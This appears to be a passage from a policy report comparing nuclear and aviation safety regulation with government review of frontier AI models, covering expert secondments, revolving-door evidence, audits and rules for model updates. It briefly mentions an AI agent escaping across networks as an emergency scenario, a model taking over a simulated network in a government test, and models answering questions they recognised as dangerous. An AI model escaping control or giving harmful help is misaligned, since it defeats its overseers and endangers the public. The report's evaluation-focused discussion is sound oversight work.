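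Opponents argued that an expert should not work for the person who has to decide. CGT Équipement's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a trade union paper, calls this separation an internationally recognised principle for health and environmental risks. If a manager needs a decision by Friday, an engineer who reports to that manager may feel pressure to call a doubt minor, while one at a separate institute reports to someone else. Batinfo reported that four unions representing staff at both bodies also warned that the upheaval would damage the bodies' ability to review files quickly and rigorously just as applications for new reactors arrived. Unions have jobs and working conditions to defend, but their warning about timing didn't depend on those interests.

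According to a Sénat report, the regulator's president replied that only its board made decisions and that the board was entirely separate from the departments involved in expert reviews. Standing groups of outside experts also advised on the most sensitive questions. On this view, the important boundary separates the board from everyone else, and a merger can preserve it.

CNDASPE, France's national commission on ethics and alerts in public health and the environment, also complained that ministers had taken a major decision without democratic consultation. Lorino asks whether the merged body will remain as open to the public, and whether cost and speed will start to compete with safety.

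The new authority has tried to meet some of these objections. According to ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024*, its board adopted the results of preparatory work on assessment and decision-making in January 2025. In its report on its first year, ASNR (2026) says it has also settled how it will publish expert opinions. Publication probably matters more than how the authority is organised. If the authority publishes an engineer's opinion with the engineer's own reasoning, and not only as a paragraph in the final decision, outsiders can still see a disagreement.

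The merger has not protected the research budget. The parliamentary report that revived the plan, published by the Assemblée nationale, had sections on increasing resources and strengthening research. In 2026, the authority's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told parliament that its non-salary budget of €135 million faced a cut of about €30 million over three years. Public Sénat reported that he expected the cut to fall on research, starting with long-term investments such as new irradiation equipment. Merging the two bodies' computer systems will take until the end of 2029.

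The merged body also still borrows experts. In October 2026, it sought an independent firm to examine the environmental impact study for two reactors that the power company EDF plans at Gravelines, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026). This shows that a regulator with about 2,000 staff can still lack the people it needs for one review. It doesn't show that the merger failed, because an environmental study requires very different expertise from reactor physics.

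After Fukushima, Japan also merged its support body into the regulator. Neither country has measured whether its regulator's decisions improved. France had more to lose from merging than Japan did, because the French institute had real expertise and spoke independently of the regulator.

### Tours of duty and emergency reserves

A *secondment* is a temporary posting of an expert from a company, university or laboratory into government, or the reverse. Borrowed staff work inside the agency and follow its instructions, but expect to return to their original employers.

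*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes a way to borrow outside experts in emergencies. Its examples include hostile hackers misusing a powerful model and an AI agent escaping and spreading across networks. The US government would need specialists within days, but even its faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

The institute gives several reasons for not relying on permanent staff alone. Hiring hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and legal pay limits would probably prevent it anyway. The people with the most current knowledge work on the newest systems, mostly outside government. Nobody can predict which specialty the next crisis will require, so permanent posts might be in the wrong fields. The institute still considers permanent staff important, and its proposal would add to them rather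 than replace them.

It examines three legal routes in detail.

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the home employer or both | Excludes companies and unaffiliated researchers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | Can't do the work of regular employees or cover staff shortages |
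| Schedule A, for a critical hiring need | Anyone | The agency | At most 60 days in a year |

None of these routes fits an AI company's employees perfectly. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university keep paying a researcher who works at an agency, so the agency gets the expert almost for free, but companies such as Anthropic and Google can't take part. An Anthropic employee can serve as a consultant but must not do the job of the agency's own testers, which may be the work the agency needs. Schedule A avoids both problems, but only for two months.

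An agency can also hire experts through contracts. It can sign agreements in advance to keep experts on call, or skip full competition if it can show "unusual and compelling urgency". Most of the conflict-of-interest rules that bind federal employees don't apply to contractors' staff, which makes it faster to bring experts in but removes a protection.

LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. A permanent office would recruit specialists, obtain their security clearances ahead of time and run joint exercises, perhaps twice a year. The reservists would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up. Advance clearance would save the most time, because approving access to the most sensitive intelligence usually takes at least six months and often a year or more.

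A crisis could also make the reservists unavailable. Universities and other employers that lend staff can end an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment at any time, and may want their best people back when an AI emergency disrupts their own work. Employees of the company whose model caused the emergency would know the most about it but have the strongest conflict of interest. If 20 members of a 100-person reserve work for that company and have to recuse themselves, and employers keep half of the other 80, the government gets 40 people. At that rate, an office that needs a team of 100 would have to recruit about 250.

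Short stays also reduce institutional memory. With two-year tours, half the staff leave every year. An official on a tour may never see the results of a decision, and may deal with a company whose staff remember the agency's last three arguments better than the agency's own staff do. Former officials whom LawAI interviewed also worried that civilians from different institutions would not know who was in charge.

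Under the earlier formula for average knowledge, replacing half the staff each year raises the average from 0.50 to 0.61 when knowledge has a half-life of one year and newcomers know nine-tenths of what they need. The same turnover lowers it from 0.91 to 0.75 when the half-life is ten years and newcomers know only half. An agency could therefore borrow experts on tours of duty to test the latest models, and rely on permanent staff to sample evidence, write decisions and remember what companies promised.

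Temporary status can create political problems too. Many short-term appointees become *special government employees*, who may serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict rules. The investor David Sacks had this status when he advised the White House on AI, and he received waivers that let him keep some technology investments. Supporters said the government would otherwise have lost his experience, while critics said the waivers left the public dependent on his restraint.

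### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

Under *delegation*, a regulator lets approved people, often the manufacturer's own employees, carry out part of its review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on it more than any other agency discussed here. A manufacturer proposes a plan for showing that a new aircraft meets each safety rule. The FAA decides which items to check itself and hands the others to a unit inside the company. The company pays the unit's members, but they sign findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the final certificate.

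The FAA delegates certification work because aircraft contain so many parts. GAO has found that people outside the agency carry out more than 90 per cent of its certification activities. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work internally would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also uses engineers who know the aircraft in detail, which is an advantage for routine items.

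The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing before the two crashes described at the start of this report. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had just over 40 staff.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions to review the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its October 2019 report found that the FAA's Boeing office had too few specialists on the project, and that they had limited experience of important technical matters. It recommended that the FAA check whether the office had enough experienced engineers, not just enough staff. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

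Its most useful finding for other regulators is that documents about the MCAS software reached different groups at different times, and none described it as a complete system. The software originally moved the tail surface by small amounts at high speed, but Boeing later gave it far more power at low speed. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood the software, they would probably have demanded a special review. The Transportation Department's inspector general added in 2021 that FAA flight-test staff had known of Boeing's change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training had not.

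A congressional investigation examined pressure inside Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did delegated work said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The survey didn't show how many had changed a finding because of it.

A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective and worth keeping, with improvements. The technical reviewers also wanted the FAA to supervise delegated work better rather than do all the testing itself.

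Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers could previously choose the members of their units under their own procedures, but the FAA must now approve each new member. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with unit members risk penalties. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of certain critical features. Congress also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists.

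The results so far mostly measure effort and attitudes. The FAA said in 2023 that it had 107 full-time staff overseeing Boeing, up from 82 in earlier years. These totals cover more than the old Boeing office, so they can't be compared with its 40-odd staff. In February 2024, a panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's changes had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with unit members. But the panel also found that retaliation was still possible and that some employees hesitated to report safety concerns.

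By then, a panel covering an unused door had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, in January 2024. Workers at the factory had left out the bolts that held it in place. That was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence about whether the FAA now judges designs better. Fatal design errors are also too rare to show within a few years whether the reforms work. A better measure would be how many serious problems FAA engineers find in delegated work after the company's unit has approved it, but nobody seems to publish that figure.

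### Licensed private governance of AI

Private evaluation goes further than delegation because the government may never examine the product. Ball (2025) argues for it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* because he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies, and developers could volunteer for oversight by one of them. A developer that met the body's standard of care would get protection from some lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its models.

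Ball's proposal depends on competition between oversight bodies. He argues that nobody knows the best way to check an AI company, so several bodies should try different methods. He also wants them to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers change models almost weekly. A private body could pay market salaries and change its tests without waiting for a legislature.

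Developers might prefer the most lenient private body. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of certifying a careless developer. If the developer can try another after each refusal, it has a 67 per cent chance of eventually getting a certificate. Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", and the government would supervise the private bodies. It would also help if a refusal by one body bound all the others until the developer had fixed the problem. But to supervise them, officials would have to recognise leniency, which takes some of the same knowledge as judging the developer.

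Other proposals emphasise access over certificates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours "trust but verify" and recommends *safe harbours*, legal protections for outsiders who test models in good faith. Without these protections, a researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may lose access or be sued for breaking the developer's terms of use.

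California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of this openness. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved before a release, but they don't have to hire any. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits of frontier developers. The Illinois approach would guarantee auditors some work, which a disclosure rule doesn't, but it could produce poor audits if it takes effect before there are enough competent auditors. The EU's code of practice allows for such a shortage. Developers that sign it need outside evaluations of their riskiest models unless they search properly and find nobody qualified.

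### Outside firms inside the process

CAISSI already borrows expertise from a private firm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI built it with the centre and released it in October 2026, but keeps the questions private. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which generally answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best models answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

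The division of labour looks sensible. The government chose chemistry, Scale supplied people and equipment, and Scale's head of policy said that officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said that the company could repeat the exercise in any field to give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". CAISI would then depend on Scale to write the questions, which is the part of the job that teaches staff most. The centre would still need at least a few people who could write such questions themselves, to tell whether a set of 600 good-looking ones left out an important route to a weapon.

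Scale also has a commercial tie to the industry, since Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. The purchase isn't evidence that anyone at Meta has seen the DualChem questions, but an official who uses them to compare Meta's model with a competitor's should know who had access to them, and should probably add questions that Scale has never seen.

Some developers have offered to let evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, talk to engineers and see failed tests that never reach a report, which would solve much of the problem of omissions. But if the promise is voluntary, the company can end the arrangement, and it still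 decides whether to release the model.

The NRC's resident inspectors also work inside the companies they oversee, but the NRC employs them and has long limited their time at any one plant. American bank supervisors have found it hard to keep their distance in similar conditions. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the banking scholar David Beim why it had failed to act on risks before the financial crisis. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim relied on a small set of interviews, so we can't tell from his report how common this was. Still, his findings are a reason not to let companies choose their own embedded evaluators, and to move evaluators on before the company's staff become their closest colleagues.

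### Who checks the checkers

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*) randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed the rules for them. Auditors there were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a common fund. Other engineers rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year the auditors could earn more for accurate readings.

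Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. They were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit under the new rules. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

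An AI law could copy this whole arrangement by having developers pay into a fund, a public body assign evaluators, and government staff repeat a random tenth of the tests. But measuring what a model can do is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and two competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree. The public body would need people who could tell whether conflicting results came from honest disagreement or careless testing.

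Non-profits avoid part of the problem. METR, for example, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. But it needs access to their unreleased models, which they can refuse. Assigning access by law would address this dependence more directly than changing who pays for evaluations.

### Do job prospects make regulators lenient?

Many objections to borrowed experts concern the jobs they may take next. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. But the official may also want to show skill, because a company that needs help with difficult regulators has reason to hire someone who found real problems. The evidence supports both possibilities.

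The clearest signs of favouritism come from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) followed US patent examiners who later joined firms that had filed applications with them. The examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to their future employers than to comparable firms. If an examiner approved 60 per cent of other applications, a 15 per cent increase would mean approving 69 per cent of the future employer's. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were recruiting. The extra patents received fewer citations, which suggests they were weaker.

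The study's design is fairly convincing because it compares how the same examiner treated different firms, so an examiner's general leniency can't explain the result. It still doesn't prove that anyone traded a patent for a job. Some examiners may just have come to like a firm whose applications they understood.

Studies of financial regulation point the other way. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tracked 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. Overall, cases whose lawyers later moved to private law firms had tougher outcomes, as measured by the damages collected, the use of criminal proceedings and whether the chief executive was a defendant. The pattern was weaker or reversed for some groups, including lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against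 the commission.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measured risk fell at US financial firms after they hired former regulators. This fits the idea that companies hire former officials for their knowledge of how to manage risk, but it would also fit if the firms had already decided to be careful and then hired someone to help.

Both financial studies found correlations, which may arise because ambitious lawyers get better cases and better jobs. The patent study has stronger evidence of cause, so favouritism deserves to be taken seriously. The findings may differ because future employers can see a lawyer win a case in public, while almost nobody rereads the thousands of small decisions a patent examiner makes. Much AI testing is more like patent examination because it happens in private, under agreements with the developer. Publishing test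 methods and having a second person recheck some decisions would make toughness easier for later employers to see and leniency harder to hide.

### Waiting, standing aside or selling shares

A *cooling-off period* restricts what officials can do for a while after they leave their agency. Under the FAA's rule, a manufacturer can hire a former FAA employee who oversaw it, but can't have that person represent it before the agency for two years. Narrow rules like this stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues, but the hope of a job can still influence officials before they leave. A full ban on joining the company would reduce that influence more, and would also deter more people from joining the agency.

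A long ban hurts an AI specialist more than a reactor engineer, because the engineer's knowledge stays useful for longer. The secrets an AI tester takes away also lose value quickly. A six-month ban might therefore protect a competitor's unreleased model nearly as well as a two-year ban, with much less harm to recruitment.

*Recusal* means that an official stands aside from cases in which they have an interest. The burden on the recruit is small, but the agency loses its best-informed person just when a model arrives from the developer they came from. If a team of 12 has three people from each of four developers, nine are left for any review involving one of those companies. A large team can tolerate that, but an agency whose only cyber specialist came from OpenAI would have nobody to test OpenAI's model for hacking ability.

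*Divestment*, selling the shares, removes the financial conflict and lets the specialist work on every case. It is also the hardest option to ask of someone on a short posting, since few people would give up years of shares for a few weeks of work. According to LawAI, US rules can treat company shares as a conflict from the day an employee receives them, even before the employee fully owns them. Shares in a private company may be impossible to sell quickly. Permanent officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains, but special government employees can't.

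France's new authority, ASNR, faces the same trade-off. It says it must remain impartial but also attract staff in a field where specialists are scarce, and it wants to encourage moves between itself and the companies it oversees. In December 2025, it set up an ethics committee that can advise on individual cases. Case-by-case advice is more flexible than a fixed ban, but it works only if the committee sometimes advises against hiring a specialist the authority badly wants.

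The least burdensome combination for AI testers is probably divestment for permanent staff who lead reviews, and recusal with a short cooling-off period for people on tours of duty. An agency could then let a former Anthropic engineer test every company's models except Anthropic's, and have a colleague from elsewhere repeat a sample of the work. This would take at least two people in each specialty, which is another reason borrowing works best for agencies that already have competent staff.

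## How licensing a reactor differs from reviewing an AI model release

A company needs the NRC's permission to build or run a reactor, but an American AI developer doesn't need the government's permission to release a model. NRC reviewers therefore decide whether a company has proved enough to go ahead, while government AI testers usually learn what they can before a date the developer has chosen.

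### A reactor from the first talks to operation

In March 2026, the NRC gave TerraPower a permit to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Liquid sodium will carry heat out of the reactor, and tanks of molten salt will store some of that heat so the plant can vary its output.

Pre-application talks began years before TerraPower applied. The company sent the NRC white papers and *topical reports*, each of which covers one method or feature that a later application can cite. The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) describes how the talks allowed TerraPower to settle regulatory questions while it was still refining the design, and allowed NRC staff to learn about an unfamiliar technology. The staff also looked for gaps in the company's draft documents. TerraPower applied on 28 March 2024. In Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, its chief executive put the application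 at 14,000 pages.

**Acceptance** came on 21 May 2024. At this step, the staff decide only whether an application is complete enough to review in detail.

The safety and environmental reviews then ran side by side. TerraPower was the first power reactor applicant to base its whole safety argument on a newer method that uses risk estimates. The company lists possible accidents, from the common to the very rare, and estimates how often each would happen and how the plant would respond. It uses the results to decide which equipment matters most and to improve the design. A reviewer has to check the list for missing accidents as well as check the calculations, because the calculations cover only the accidents listed. For the environmental review, the staff published a draft in June 2025, took comments at a meeting in Kemmerer and finished in October.

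Questions and audits took up much of the safety review. In an audit, the regulator's staff read the company's calculations and talk to its engineers. They can then limit their formal questions to what they need for the decision, and the company's answers go on the official record. TerraPower revised its safety report in October 2025 and replaced parts of two chapters on 19 November, less than two weeks before the staff issued their final evaluation.

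The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards heard from TerraPower and the staff over five days in October and wrote to the commissioners on 16 November. It supported the permit but listed matters to examine closely before the plant operates, such as sodium fires and proof that the cooling works without pumps.

The hearing was in writing because nobody had asked to contest the application. The commissioners sent nine questions in January 2026. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, the commissioners check that the staff's findings are "reasonably supported in logic and fact" rather than repeat the staff's review. One question was about sodium, which reacts with air, water and concrete. The staff and TerraPower both replied that existing fire standards were good enough for this stage.

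The decision followed on 4 March, and the staff issued the permit five days later. The permit allows construction but does not approve the design. One of the greatest uncertainties is what would happen if sodium and molten salt mixed inside a heat exchanger. TerraPower still has to research this, and a proposed permit condition would require it to report the results every year. The reviewers' hardest task was therefore to decide which uncertainties could safely be resolved later.

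The NRC stays involved for decades more, through construction and operation. Its inspectors monitor construction, which TerraPower expects to finish by the end of February 2031. The company must also submit a final safety report and get a separate operating licence. Resident inspectors then work at the plant for as long as it runs.

Press reports describe the NRC's review of TerraPower's construction permit application as nine, eight or five months early, depending on what they count. The staff planned to complete their safety evaluation in 27 months, by August 2026, and finished in about 18. The commissioners made their decision three months later, so the whole process ended about five months ahead of the original date. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* adds that in July 2025 the agency set a tighter target of the end of that year, which it missed.

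The hearing accounts for about ten weeks of this. Longstreth and colleagues recommend abolishing hearings that nobody has requested. The Kemmerer hearing changed little, which supports their recommendation, but the staff and the company did have to explain publicly why the fire questions could wait. The commissioners could probably get the same answers by publishing their questions during the staff's review.

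### NuScale's 42 months

NuScale, which designs small water-cooled reactors, asked the NRC for a *design certification*. This approves a standard design independently of any particular site, so that later applicants can build it without reopening the questions the certification settled.

| | NuScale | Kemmerer |
|---|---|---|
| What the NRC approved | A standard design | Construction at one site, but not the design |
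| Length of application | Over 12,000 pages | 14,000 pages |
| Company's preparation | Over 2 million labour hours | About 1 million staff hours |
| Planned safety review | 42 months | 27 months |
| Actual safety review | 42 months | About 18 months |

World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* gives NuScale's figures for its own work and puts the company's spending at over $500 million. TerraPower's million hours come from Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). Kemmerer's review was quicker partly because a construction permit leaves the final design for later, so comparing the two review times doesn't show how much more efficient the NRC has become.

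The NRC's fees were much smaller than NuScale's own costs. An industry presentation from April 2018, available from the NRC, listed $29 million in fees after 14 months and projected a total of $55 million to $65 million, plus $12 million for eight years of earlier talks. That fits the agency's other reviews. The NRC spent an average of 179,395 staff hours on each of six design certifications, ranging from 108,000 to 257,104. Those average hours equal about 120 people working for a year, if each can bill 1,500 hours, and would cost about $57 million at the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour.

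NuScale spent about 11 times as many hours preparing as an average NRC review takes. A regulator has the capacity to license reactors because the applicant has to do most of the work.

Dave, who proposed that AI agents handle routine exchanges, contrasts NuScale's "$500 million" and seven years with the 18 months the White House now wants. But $500 million matches what NuScale spent on its own work, and a company would still have to design and test its reactor even if those exchanges were faster.

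The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) found that NuScale applied before it had finished its pipe design and important tests. For example, test results for a new type of emergency cooling valve were not available. Later tests led to many changes in the valve system, so the staff had to review parts of it again. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues. NuScale had asked for 60 days to answer each formal question, twice what the NRC proposed, and met that limit about 70 per cent of the time.

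The NRC also found faults in its own work. It had divided the application among specialist branches, and reviewers didn't always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant, so some spent too long on minor matters. The agency recommended a small core team from several disciplines that would stay with a project from the start. It used such a team for Kemmerer and credits the team with some of the time saved.

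Nobody has built the 50-megawatt NuScale reactor that the NRC certified. NuScale raised the output of each unit to 77 megawatts, which required another review, and the NRC approved the new design in May 2025, two months early. Even in a slow industry, a company can replace its design by the time the regulator has finished reviewing it.

### Deadlines of 12 and 18 months

Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to set fixed deadlines for final decisions, of at most 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for keeping an existing one running. The NRC has since matched its review schedules to those periods, but by the end of June 2026 it had left binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rule. In March, it also proposed finishing contested hearings within a few months, partly by starting them sooner and limiting the documents each side can demand.

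Whether the Kemmerer review would have met an 18-month deadline depends on how the deadline is defined. The staff's review took about 18 months, but the commissioners' decision came more than 21 months after the application was accepted. If the deadline had applied to the final decision and run from acceptance, this widely praised review would have been more than three months late.

The best evidence on how deadlines affect safety reviews comes from medicines. The FDA works to agreed deadlines in return for drug companies' fees. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and that serious new warnings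 were also more common for these drugs.

Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate was very uncertain. The data were compatible with odds from 1.3 to 27.8 times as high. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that correcting them left the link statistically insignificant. Carpenter and his co-authors reran their analysis and maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. A larger 2012 study, also led by Carpenter, found that approvals clustered before deadlines and again linked these approvals to later problems.

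The finding is plausible, but the size of the effect is unsettled and nobody has shown that the deadlines caused it. A drug still under review near its deadline may have been a harder case from the start. The NRC should record how often staff settle a difficult question, or postpone it to the next licence, in the last two months of a review. Inspectors could later check whether those questions caused more trouble than the ones staff settled earlier.

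### An AI model from training to release

An AI developer starts testing a model before training ends. The developer itself chooses the tests, decides what results would be worrying, adds safeguards and judges whether the model passed. It then publishes a report, often called a *system card*, at about the time of release.

Government testers may get the model before the public does. Under their agreements with developers, UK AISI and CAISI can run their own tests, often on a version with some safeguards switched off. They give their findings to the developer, which can fix a problem, delay the release or go ahead.

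UK AISI, for example, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it received in April 2026. In one exercise, the model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and was the first model to complete the task. But the simulation had no defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

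Ten attempts are enough to show that a model has an ability but not to measure it well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. A reviewer deciding whether the model's success rate was below a legal limit would need many more runs.

Anthropic had already limited the model to selected organisations when it announced the model, six days before the institute published its test. The published results therefore can't have caused that decision, though private findings may have influenced it. The six-day gap also doesn't show how long the test took, because the institute could have started before the announcement.

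CNA reports that CAISI has a role in the US administration's framework for testing the most advanced AI systems before deployment. But a developer that disputes a finding or runs short of time can still release the model.

### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power, most of it over models already on the market. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Those that sign the code of practice send the AI Office a safety report on each of these models, normally by the time it is released.

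The office can then request more information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself under Article 92. It can also demand access to the model for these tests, a power that neither UK AISI nor CAISI has. A company that ignores a request, misleads the office or obstructs a test risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, but published accounts disagree about the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives the 29th. The earlier date is more likely. Mätzler's firm represents developers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI") in dealings with the office, and 24 August was a Monday, whereas the 29th was a Saturday, an odd day to send formal requests. The office could still have sent some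 letters later that week.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

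A lawyer or policy officer can check whether a training summary exists and covers the required points, but judging an answer about outside evaluations takes someone who knows which tests the developer could have run and didn't. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower could help with the hardest part of a review by telling officials about a test the company left out.

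### The two reviews compared

| | Commercial reactor in the US | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to refuse | The NRC can refuse a permit or licence | UK AISI and CAISSI have none; the AI Office can restrict a model on the market |
| Burden of proof | The company must show that the plant is safe enough | EU developers must document how they handle risk; British and US testers have to find problems themselves |
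| Stability of the design | Mostly settled before operation, though it can change during review | The developer can change the model, its instructions or its tools within weeks |
| Predictive theory | Physics predicts much of the plant's behaviour | No theory reliably predicts a new model's abilities |
| Test access | Calculations, laboratory data and parts; the plant doesn't exist yet | The finished model, if the developer agrees or EU law requires it |
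| Review time | 18 and 42 months for the two safety reviews above | Usually days or weeks before release |
| Later changes | The operator can make some alone; others need approval | The developer decides, though it may have to update its documents |
| Recall | The NRC can order a shutdown | A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not copies that people have downloaded |
| Skills needed | Heat transfer, materials, accident analysis, inspection | Machine learning, statistics, test design, and fields such as cyber security and biology |

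AI testers have a large advantage over reactor reviewers because they can examine the finished product. The NRC's staff judged Kemmerer from documents, and no one can test a full-sized reactor by letting it melt down. A tester can have an AI model attempt the same attack a thousand times at little risk if the test environment is secure.

Reactor reviewers have better theory than AI reviewers. They can do a great deal with a few measurements because physics lets them predict what happens in between. AI reviewers have the same problem that nuclear reviewers had with software, since they can't conclude that a model which failed at two hacking tasks will fail at a third. They need many tests and still can't be sure about situations the tests didn't cover.

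### Changes after approval

Operators constantly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and install new equipment. The NRC would have little time for anything else if it had to fully review every change, so its rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets operators make some changes without asking first.

The operator compares the proposed change with the plant's safety report. It has to apply for a licence amendment if the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or of a failure of important equipment. It also has to apply if the change would make a new type of accident possible, cause equipment to fail with a new kind of result, push a barrier such as the fuel's metal cladding past its design limit, depart from the safety report's method of analysis, or alter the operating limits in the licence. Otherwise it can go ahead, but has to keep a written evaluation and send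 the NRC a summary at least every two years.

This works only if the operator's engineers recognise when a change matters. Southern California Edison used the rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube in one of them leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other. A computer program had underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes. Edison permanently closed the plant in 2013, and the NRC's inspector general later concluded that agency inspectors had missed chances to question the company's evaluation.

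An equivalent rule for AI would have to turn each of the reactor terms into something a tester can measure.

| Reactor rule | What a rule for model updates would have to define |
|---|---|
| The plant in the safety report | The exact model, instructions, tools and safeguards that reviewers examined |
| Accidents in the safety report | Particular harms, such as helping someone break into a hospital's network |
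| A "more than minimal" increase | How far a success rate may rise, and how many test runs the developer must do |
| A new type of accident | New abilities, tools or uses that would need a fresh review |
| Limits on barriers | The smallest share of harmful requests that safeguards must stop |
| The method of analysis | Which tests count, so that a developer can't switch to easier ones |

The rule in the third row is hard to apply. Suppose the old version of a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5 per cent of the time, and the rule forbids a rise to 10 per cent. The developer would need about 435 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise with an ordinary statistical test. That is practical for a short task but much harder for one that takes an AI agent a whole day.

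Small changes also add up. If each of ten updates raises the success rate by a tenth, no single update looks important, but together they raise it from 5 to 13 per cent. The rule would therefore have to compare each update with the last version that reviewers examined, not with the version before it.

In 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. This measure is easy to calculate but a poor guide to danger, because a developer can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing. Measuring the updated model's abilities would be more useful for deciding whether it needs review.

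### Ten new leaders during one review

Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of how capable AI models are. By its count, the lead on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. At that pace, ten or eleven new leaders would appear during an 18-month NRC review, and hardly anyone would still want to use the reviewed model by the time the report was finished.

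By the same calculation, an agency that reviewed every new leader would have about 11 reviews under way at any time if each took 18 months. With eight people on each review, it would need nearly 90 reviewers. If each review took six weeks, the agency would usually have just one under way, and eight people could do the work. The agency would also have to review dangerous models that never led the index, so its workload would be larger than these figures.

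This is a strong argument against copying the NRC's timetable, but it does not rule out licensing. An NRC review takes eighteen months because staff must examine thousands of pages about a machine that nobody has built. An AI regulator could start while a model was still in training, review several models at once and concentrate on what had changed since the developer's last one. It could also ignore models below a set level of ability. Developers release models quickly partly because nothing stops them. If each release needed approval, they would probably make fewer, larger releases.

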